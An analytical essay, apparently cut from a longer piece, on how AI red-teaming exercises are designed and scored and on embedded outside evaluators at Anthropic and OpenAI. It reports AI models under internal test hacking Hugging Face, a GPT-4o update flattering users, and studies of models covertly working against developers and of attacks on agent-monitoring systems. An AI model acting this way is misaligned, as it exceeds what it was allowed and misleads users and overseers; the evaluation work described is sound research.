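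Random assignment made the results for different groups comparable. In an open exercise, a difference between groups could mean that people tried harder to provoke remarks about some of them. The model was not significantly more likely to produce hateful or stereotyped text about any one race or gender, but it was more likely to do so about some combinations of race and gender, including some groups of non-White women.

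Weidinger and colleagues also sorted conversations from four sources into 20 themes. Besides STAR, they used Anthropic's 2022 exercise, a 2023 public contest at the DEF CON hacker conference with fairly open instructions, and conversations in which ordinary users had flagged a chatbot's behavior. The table gives six of the themes as shares of each source's conversations:

| Theme | Anthropic | DEF CON | STAR | Flagged by users |
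|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender and race bias, women | 4% | 1% | 25% | 2% |
| Help with malicious acts | 21% | Under 1% | Under 1% | Under 1% |
| Medicine and wellness | 4% | 4% | 14% | 4% |
| Passwords and account security | Under 1% | 12% | Under 1% | 3% |
| Advice and recommendations | Under 1% | Under 1% | 1% | 30% |
| Software and image analysis | Under 1% | Under 1% | 0% | 13% |

STAR's instructions steered red-teamers to the areas the researchers wanted tested. They also produced a fairly even spread across the targeted races and genders, except for a few groups for which the researchers could not recruit enough people. But STAR's conversations were no more evenly spread across the 20 themes than Anthropic's or DEF CON's. The three most common themes made up 56% of STAR's conversations, 52% of Anthropic's and 43% of DEF CON's.

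Weidinger and colleagues conclude that open instructions do not give broader coverage than structured ones. They may be right, but the exercises used different people and models, so the comparison was not controlled, as they acknowledge.

None of the exercises came close to matching what users flagged. The last two themes in the table account for 44% of the flagged conversations but no more than about 1% of any exercise. Some of this gap is harmless, because users may flag answers that are merely useless, and STAR's red-teamers could not upload files. Still, the gap suggests that people trying to make a chatbot misbehave, with or without a list of rules, rarely use it the way its customers do.

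Telling red-teamers what to look for makes sense when a developer wants to fill a known gap or compare two models on the same risks. But red-teamers who spend their time on the developer's list are unlikely to find much outside it.

### Whether an attempt succeeded

People often disagree about whether a red-teamer's attempt worked. Ganguli and colleagues had three reviewers rate the success of 1,000 attempts on the five-point scale the red-teamers had used. Agreement among the three reviewers and the red-teamer, measured by kappa, was 0.32. It rose to 0.49 when the researchers reduced the ratings to success or failure, and to 0.55 when they also left out the red-teamer's rating. Some attempts asked for instructions on making weapons or drugs, and the researchers did not know whether workers had the expertise to judge the replies.

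STAR's rules were more specific than "behave badly", but agreement was still only about 0.5 on a similar scale. The annotators' written explanations help show why. Annotators disagreed about whether a story about discrimination promoted it or only described it, and about whether to blame the model when the red-teamer had pushed it into a harmful reply.

When two annotators' ratings were far apart, a third person read both explanations and gave their own rating. These arbitrators usually agreed partly with each side. The researchers kept all three ratings, so the minority view stayed on record. Arbitration exposed unclear wording in the rules, but the study had no independent standard to check whether the arbitrators' ratings were more accurate.

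For hate speech and stereotypes, Weidinger and colleagues usually chose annotators who belonged to the group concerned. In 45% of cases, these matched annotators judged that the model had broken the rule, compared with 39% for unmatched annotators. (The paper's text gives 30% for the unmatched group, but its tables don't support that figure.) The difference was clear for hate speech (50% against 41%), but the difference for stereotypes (44% against 41%) could be due to chance.

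The researchers call the matched annotations more sensitive, but a higher rate of "yes" answers could equally come from a lower threshold for saying "yes" (a lower response criterion, in signal detection terms). Still, the annotators' explanations suggest that the two groups noticed different things. Matched annotators more often objected to indirect references and "positive" stereotypes, while unmatched annotators more often objected when the model failed to challenge a user's offensive remark.

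Matched annotators had also read that people like them were best placed to judge harm to their group. If unmatched annotators were not told something similar, some of the difference may come from the instructions rather than the annotators' experience. Matching the red-teamers made no clear difference. They got the model to break the assigned rule in 26% of attempts when they targeted their own group and 29% when they targeted another.

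Red-teaming researchers often take their definition of a successful attack from others. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 76 papers on red-teaming and found that only five developed their own definition of harm, while 23 gave none. Most of the others borrowed a definition from earlier work or relied on an automated evaluator.

Wan and colleagues then ran eight automated evaluators on the same 1,040 replies from two older models, Llama-2 and Llama-3. The success rate was 4.4% for Llama-2 and 1.9% for Llama-3 under one evaluator, but 3.5% and 7.7% under another. The choice of evaluator could therefore determine which model looked safer. One of the researchers labeled the replies by hand and found little difference between the models.

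Evaluators disagreed partly because they had different ideas of harm, such as whether an absurd fake news story counts, and partly because of errors. One evaluator, for example, flagged many replies in which the model had refused to help with weapons.

All eight evaluators gave the same verdict on 89% of the replies, but nearly all of those replies were failed attempts. The evaluators disagreed on 39 of the 48 replies that the researcher had labeled as successes.

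*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) likens careless comparisons of success rates to comparing three-year survival under one medical treatment with two-year survival under another. Two rates are comparable only if they measure comparable things, which depends on the goals of the attempts and the definition of success. A shared brief helps with both, but any mistakes in it will affect everyone who uses it.

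### Who writes the list

OpenAI's own teams generally make the first decisions about what to test, because they know the early results and what the model can probably do. Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems*, explain that OpenAI then picks outside experts to fit those priorities. The priorities for GPT-4 included natural science and cybersecurity, while misinformation and bias mattered more for the image generator DALL-E 3.

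Red-teamers' instructions may describe the model, its safeguards, the priority risks and the format for reporting results. When OpenAI wants to discover new risks, it often gives testers open-ended instructions. Testers can add to the list of risks as they work. Afterward, OpenAI decides whether each finding violates its policies and, if no policy applies, whether to write one.

Ahmad and colleagues report that open-ended testing of DALL-E 3 uncovered gaps involving misleading images, sexual content and self-harm. A careful brief telling testers what to look for might have included all of these familiar categories. Red-teamers found a less predictable problem in GPT-4o, which sometimes imitated the user's voice. Neither example includes a comparison group with different instructions.

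Government exercises also start from a list. In a pilot by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, described by NIST (2025), red-teamers tried to make three kinds of chatbot break specific rules. For instance, they tried to get a meal planner to suggest ingredients that a user couldn't eat. Other testers used the same kinds of chatbot for ordinary purposes, such as planning a meal. NIST published example scores for rule violations, where 10 is the highest risk:

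| Chatbot | Told to break the rules | Told to use it normally |
|---|---|---|
| TV information | 5.40 | 3.26 |
| Meal planner | 4.24 | 2.50 |
| Travel planner | 3.87 | 3.42 |

Telling testers to break a rule apparently helped expose violations of it, though the testers may have differed in other ways. NIST's *ARIA Annotation* describes training for the people who judged the conversations. Annotators still could not determine whether the chatbot had broken a rule in 15% of one set of 741 judgments.

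NIST also asked red-teamers whether they had produced harmful results outside the assigned scenario. The question takes almost no effort to add, and it lets people with a narrow brief report problems the brief left out.

Participants in another exercise worked from NIST's framework of AI risks and found 139 new ways around safeguards, according to The Decoder's *Political pressure reportedly kept a major AI vulnerability study under wraps*. People told what to look for can evidently still find new methods, but those methods may all lead to harms the framework already lists. Outsiders could not check, because the results were unpublished when The Decoder reported on them.

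Some problems may not show up in any conversation with a chatbot. *Red-Teaming in the Public Interest* (Singh, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues, 2025), which draws on 26 interviews and visits to three public red-teaming events, objects that the public gets to test only finished systems. It argues that red-teamers should also examine the organization that builds a model and the society that uses it. A brief that only asks people to type prompts rules this out, even if it lets them choose the topics.

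### Changing only the instructions

The closest thing to a controlled experiment used AI models as the red-teamers. In *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026) took instructions from five real exercises, including Anthropic's, and rewrote them to name one of three kinds of harm at one of three levels of detail. For example, the broadest version might name physical harm, the next might name loss of life, and the narrowest might name a particular way of causing death. The same AI model then followed each of the 45 versions to red-team five target models.

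The success rate was 18.3% with the broadest instructions, 16.1% with the middle level and 17.3% with the narrowest, but the ranking varied by type of harm. The narrowest instructions had the highest success rate for psychological harm, at 22.7%, and the broadest had the highest for physical harm, at 14.6%.

Red-teamers' attempts succeeded more often when their instructions included examples (21.7% against 14.4%) and less often when the instructions defined harm (15.1% against 18.7%). But whether the instructions had examples or definitions depended on the exercise, so other differences between the five exercises could be responsible. Attempts made under the same instructions also probably resemble each other, so the 20,812 usable attempts are weaker evidence than the same number of independent attempts would be.

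Feffer and colleagues conclude that coverage is largely a design decision, and that finding few harms in an area is evidence about the instructions as well as the model. The conclusion is sound, but their experiment measured how often attempts succeeded, not how many different harms they uncovered, so a red-teamer who repeatedly elicited the same harmful reply would score well.

None of these studies randomly assigned people to open or directed instructions for the same model and compared the range of harms they found. Researchers could do this with a model containing planted faults, only some of which are on the directed group's list. They would then know which planted faults both groups missed.

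### A problem nobody was told to check

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made the model flatter users, fuel their anger and encourage impulsive decisions. The company began withdrawing the update within days. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company had discussed this risk but had not explicitly asked its hands-on testers to look for it, and had no test for it before launch.

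Some of OpenAI's internal testers still said that the model's behavior felt slightly off. But the formal tests looked good and users in a small trial liked the update, so OpenAI released it, which it later called the wrong decision. If the testers had been told to look for flattery, they might have collected examples, which would have been harder to dismiss than a vague impression.

This case is well known because the testers turned out to be right. Testers may have similar doubts about many updates that cause no trouble. To learn how much weight to give such doubts, a company would have to record them before every release and later check which ones pointed to a real problem.

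## Outside evaluators working inside AI companies

The testers who thought GPT-4o felt slightly off worked for the company about to release it. In 2026, AI companies began to let outsiders do similar work in their offices, with access to internal systems, documents and staff. Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026) call this an *embedded assessment* in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*.

Outside evaluators have usually tested a nearly finished model over the internet. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests miss risks that arise while a company is still developing a model or using it internally. These tests also can't show whether the company would notice if the model misbehaved.

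Evaluators working inside an AI company need its engineers to explain how its systems work. But engineers who explain a system also pass on their ideas about what could go wrong with it. The evaluators therefore receive a kind of training from the company they are evaluating, even if nobody intends it.

### Two pilots

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, carried out the first embedded assessment at Anthropic in March 2026. One METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of the systems that Anthropic uses to monitor and secure its AI agents, and found several new vulnerabilities, some of which Anthropic has since fixed. According to METR, none of the vulnerabilities severely undermined the main claims in Anthropic's report on whether its model might commit sabotage. Anthropic received the full 26-page report on the assessment, while some METR staff saw a redacted version.

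METR described one of the flaws as very hard to spot without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure, which is a good argument for having evaluators work inside the company. The argument would be stronger if a second tester had tried the same task from outside.

The second assessment followed an incident in July, when models that OpenAI was testing internally hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Two METR staff members and a contractor for Redwood Research, an AI safety group, produced METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). They spent six days at OpenAI in July and August.

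OpenAI supplied the records for this investigation. The investigators asked how it had put the datasets together and requested a fuller set of transcripts because the first set had limitations. Charnock and colleagues report that they could not query the model involved or directly inspect the relevant infrastructure data. They also had so much material that they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

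### Anthropic's access for METR

In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to ongoing access for outside evaluators and compared them to the supervisors who work inside banks. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a team from METR had started receiving "employee-like access". The team's six members use the company's equipment, workspace and internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic cannot veto the team's reports but can require redactions, according to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026).

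Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* for METR under an earlier, more restrictive agreement. They saw only Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have redacted or blocked their review, but it redacted nothing.

The right to redact mattered much more in November. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR could freely publish its broadest conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that the information could help other AI developers move faster. METR had the right to disclose the redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted evidence. Readers therefore know that much of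 the evidence is missing, but they can't check whether it supports the conclusions.

### OpenAI's four agreements

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also promised "employee-like access" in September. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* followed in November, with agreements covering four organizations:

| Assessor | What it examines | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people for four months; two public reports |
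| METR | Misbehavior during OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | METR sets its own priorities within that run |
| Transluce | How well OpenAI's own tests detect deception, manipulation and similar behavior | Six weeks from early December; one public report |
| Goodfire | What models' internal workings reveal about their training | Mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, with some findings published |

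The evaluators' scopes are narrow, though METR chooses what to look for within its scope. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the fullest account of the terms. OpenAI must approve each member of Transluce's team and selects the tests and documents the team sees. Transluce can ask for more, and will publish what it requested and whether OpenAI agreed.

Transluce will have access to at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but it can publish results only about released models. This restriction is serious because risks inside the company are one of the main reasons to embed evaluators. The safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the complete findings.

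Under an unusual rule, Apollo Research cannot publish what it learns from conversations with OpenAI employees unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently, according to the terms quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026). This protects readers from office rumors, but it also means that if an engineer says a safety check rarely works, Apollo may need OpenAI to confirm the criticism. If OpenAI declines, Apollo can say so and explain how this limits its conclusions. *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (Apollo Research, 2026) calls Apollo's right to describe these limits "meta-transparency" and treats it as essential to the agreement.

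OpenAI may request redactions of confidential information, though under Apollo's terms it can't do so just because a finding is unfavorable. It also wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them, a principle described in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026). A delay is reasonable when publication would help attackers, but much less so when the finding is that a company ignored its own policy.

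Even these terms give evaluators more freedom than they had in June. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol from outside, OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve what it published.

Critics say OpenAI has not kept Altman's promise, and Transluce itself says its access is not comparable to an employee's. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, complained that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such assessments and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors. It also said that assessors can ask to speak to employees whom OpenAI has not approved in advance.

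Von Arx wants evaluators to interview staff because "They help you find your blind spots." Interviews do help evaluators find problems that they have missed and the staff have noticed, but are much less likely to reveal what both groups have missed.

### How a team can find more and still miss more

Suppose a company's systems have 20 serious weaknesses. Twelve are of kinds that its engineers worry about, and eight are of kinds they have never considered. A team working from outside finds three of the first 12 and two of the other eight. A second team works inside the company and learns about the systems from the engineers. It finds nine of the first 12 but only one of the other eight.

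The embedded team found twice as many weaknesses, so the company would sensibly prefer it. But that team found half as many of the ones that nobody at the company would have thought to look for. A list of topics can narrow a red-teamer's search in the same way.

This would be a form of capture if the team then reported that the company was safe despite evidence to the contrary, even if no one was greedy or dishonest. At least four things can bias an embedded evaluator toward the company's view, and they need different remedies.

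Money is the most familiar source of pressure. An evaluator who depends on the host's fees has a reason to judge it leniently, as Gujarat's pollution auditors did. Transluce is not accepting payment from OpenAI, although OpenAI covers its computing, equipment and workspace. Anthropic says that evaluators should not hold equity in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally.

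An unpaid evaluator may still hope for future access or a job. Transluce and OpenAI plan a more complete assessment in early 2027, with broader access, but have not settled the details. A harsh report could make that negotiation harder, whether or not OpenAI would retaliate. Mowshowitz also cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. Its refusal suggests that Goodfire was not simply after the money, but few evaluators could forget that the company they were assessing might want to buy them.

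Evaluators can also lean toward the company they evaluate because they share backgrounds and friends with its staff. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research center that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges (*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, 2026) quotes this disclosure and argues that accountants with comparable ties would probably have to withdraw from an audit. Influence through such ties resembles the cultural capture that James Kwak described among financial regulators.

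Finally, evaluators depend on the host company's explanations. Even a wealthy evaluator who had no friends at the company, disliked AI companies and never wanted to work for one would have to ask an engineer what a log file meant. If the engineer honestly but wrongly called one kind of entry harmless, the evaluator might skip thousands of such entries. Limits on payments and friendships would not prevent this.

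### Evidence from METR's disagreements

METR has publicly disagreed with Anthropic more than once. In May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic had not adequately supported its conclusion about the risks of automating AI research, and Anthropic planned changes to its report. In November, METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that catastrophic risks from the company's July models were low, but considered it plausible that those models had crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

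Gyges's conclusion that METR cannot be a meaningful check therefore seems too strong. An organization that only repeated its host's view would not have written either review, and the March pilot found real faults. His argument about power is stronger. METR can find a problem and publish its opinion, but it can't make Anthropic act, and Anthropic can end METR's access.

The disagreements still don't measure how accurate METR is, because an evaluator can object to one conclusion while accepting the assumptions behind ten others.

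### Examiners in banks and nuclear plants

Amodei's comparison with bank supervisors leaves out that US law gives bank examiners access to banks, whereas AI companies invite their evaluators and write much of the agreement. Limits like OpenAI's do apply to inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency, which checks that countries do not divert nuclear material to weapons. Charnock and colleagues note that these inspectors may visit only agreed points within declared facilities. The country under inspection must also consent to each inspector, and its representatives may accompany them.

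Legal authority does not guarantee independence either. In 2009, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked David Beim, a finance professor, to review how it had supervised banks before the financial crisis. His *Report on Systemic Risk and Bank Supervision*, based largely on interviews, found that supervisors were too deferential to banks, that staff were reluctant to contradict their superiors, and that the search for consensus weakened their findings. An examiner may therefore see a problem but fail to get it into the final report. But the interviews took place after the crisis, when the mistakes were obvious, and could not show whether working inside banks had caused the deference.

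*Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2014) had a better design because it compared how federal and state examiners treated the same bank. It studied American banks that alternate between the two on a schedule fixed by law. Federal examiners lowered banks' ratings almost twice as often as state examiners. The state examiners' leniency was associated with more bank failures, which suggests that the federal examiners were not just being harsh.

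The study found that the state examiners gave more weight to the local economy, and that differences in resources may have played a part. It found no support for the idea that they were hoping for jobs at the banks. The result shows the value of having a second organization, with different priorities, examine the same bank. It doesn't show that moving individual examiners around would help, because the schedule alternates whole agencies.

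Closeness can also improve supervision. Gopalan, Kalda and Manela (2021), in *Hub-and-Spoke Regulation and Bank Leverage*, found that after a US bank regulator closed some of its field offices, the banks those offices had supervised paid out more cash, borrowed more and became more likely to fail, compared with similar banks in the same area at the same time. Nearby supervisors had apparently restrained them. This is only indirect evidence about embedded evaluators, because the supervisors worked from field offices in the same region rather than inside the banks.

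The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations resident inspectors at nuclear power plants but has long limited their time at any one plant to seven years. The aim is to give inspectors time to learn how the plant works while limiting friendships with its staff. The rule is a precaution and isn't evidence about whether seven years is too long.

Embedded AI evaluators have so far stayed for days, weeks or months, so a seven-year limit would not affect them. Evaluators also need the host's explanations most when they first arrive. Rotating them every three months would prevent close friendships, but each new team would have to ask the same engineers how everything worked.

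### What the proposed safeguards would change

Several groups have proposed rules to keep evaluators independent. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) call for auditors to disclose their financial ties, for standard terms that stop companies from shopping for a friendly auditor, and for research into other ways to pay for audits. Staff of METR, Apollo Research and Transluce helped write the paper. They know auditing well but would also benefit from demand for it.

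The AI Evaluator Forum has published a standard called AEF-1 on the minimum conditions under which evaluators should operate. Transluce will use it to describe the conditions of its work at OpenAI. The table compares these and other safeguards:

| Safeguard | What it mainly addresses | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure of working conditions, as with AEF-1 | Readers' ignorance of all four pressures | The pressures themselves |
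| No equity in the host | Money | Hopes of access or a job |
| Pooled funding | Money | The host's choice of whom to admit |
| Waiting periods before changing jobs | Hopes of a job | Hopes of access |
| Editorial control | Pressure to change a report | Bias in the evaluator's own judgment |
| Several evaluators | Shared background, if their backgrounds differ | Explanations they all get from the same staff |
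| Rotation | Friendships with the host's staff | Greater dependence on explanations |

Disclosure helps readers decide how far to trust a report, but they still have to guess how much a friendship or a missing document affected the conclusion. Disclosure can also increase bias, as it did among the experienced valuators who favored their client more after disclosing a conflict.

Pooled funding would work like the central fund in Gujarat, which was combined with random assignment of auditors. Without random assignment, the fund would change only who pays the evaluator. But random assignment would be hard to copy for embedded assessments because few organizations are qualified to do them, and a company might refuse to share its secrets with the one it was assigned.

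Waiting periods can serve different purposes. Charnock and colleagues mainly discuss barring evaluators from joining the host's competitors, to protect the host's secrets. On its own, that rule could make a job at the host more attractive by ruling out jobs at its competitors. A US rule instead makes some senior bank examiners wait one year before taking paid work from a bank they examined. Brundage and colleagues want waiting periods for people moving in either direction between companies and auditors.

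Evaluators with editorial control can publish conclusions that the host company dislikes. METR had this control in an earlier project, *METR's Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, for which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it access to internal models. According to METR, the companies approved which private evidence it could disclose but could not edit the report. This arrangement helps protect the evaluators' conclusions, but readers may not see all the evidence they need to check them.

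Charnock and colleagues also mention that companies could be reassured by a clause letting them withdraw before an assessor publishes. Such a clause would undo most of the benefit of editorial control. If ten companies hosted assessments and the four with bad results withdrew, the public would see six good reports and no bad ones. The paper's own recommendations are better: detailed reports at least every quarter, with a narrow right to redact and a statement of whether the redactions matter.

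Evaluators can catch each other's mistakes only if they examine the same thing, and OpenAI's four assessors mostly have different tasks. An evaluator that works at several companies can notice when one neglects a risk that another takes seriously, but it won't notice a risk that the whole industry neglects.

### Letting outsiders judge the evidence

None of the safeguards in the table does much to reduce evaluators' dependence on the host's explanations. Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance that at least make this dependence visible. At the lowest level, which they consider the best of current practice, auditors rely heavily on information from the company. At the highest, auditors could rule out serious deception by the company, though nobody yet knows how. Brundage and colleagues also want auditors to choose their own criteria instead of only checking against the company's.

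Even an honest company could mislead its evaluators. Ajeya Cotra, who took part in the OpenAI investigation, proposes that evaluators publish as much of their evidence as possible. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that scientists could then reach their own conclusions and tell which evaluators are competent. These scientists would also bring different backgrounds, as well as different incentives, because they stand to gain less than company employees from faster AI development.

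Bringing in outside evaluators is probably the best remedy for mistaken explanations, because someone who never met the engineers can look at the same log and ask why everyone ignored much of it. Cotra thinks the report on the Hugging Face incident came fairly close to the ideal, although it left out the investigators' prompts and code. The November report on Anthropic's research fell much further short, because the most informative evidence was also the most useful to competitors. When a company has good reasons to keep evidence secret, a second team could review it under the same confidentiality rules. Ideally, that team would record its own interpretation before hearing the company's.

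### What nobody has measured

No published study has measured how a host's briefing changes what embedded AI evaluators find. The March pilot counted vulnerabilities but had no comparison team and no list of the vulnerabilities that remained. No record shows whether evaluators' views move toward the host's over several months. If they did, the evaluators might be absorbing the company's assumptions or learning that some of their early worries were mistaken.

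An experiment could separate these explanations. A small group at the company would plant harmless faults in a copy of its systems, including some of the kind its engineers worry about and some they don't. The engineers who brief the evaluators would not know about the faults. One team of evaluators would get the usual briefing on its first day. Another would have the same access but would write its own list of risks and search for a week before meeting the engineers. If the briefed team found more of the expected faults and fewer of the unexpected ones, companies would have a good reason to delay the briefing.

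Before a model's internal release, an embedded team and a team with only public information could also each forecast, for example, the probability that the company will have to restrict the model's access within three months. Scoring many of these forecasts would show whether working inside makes evaluators more accurate. The questions would have to be about smaller failures, because catastrophes are too rare to score this way. Someone other than the company would have to choose the questions.
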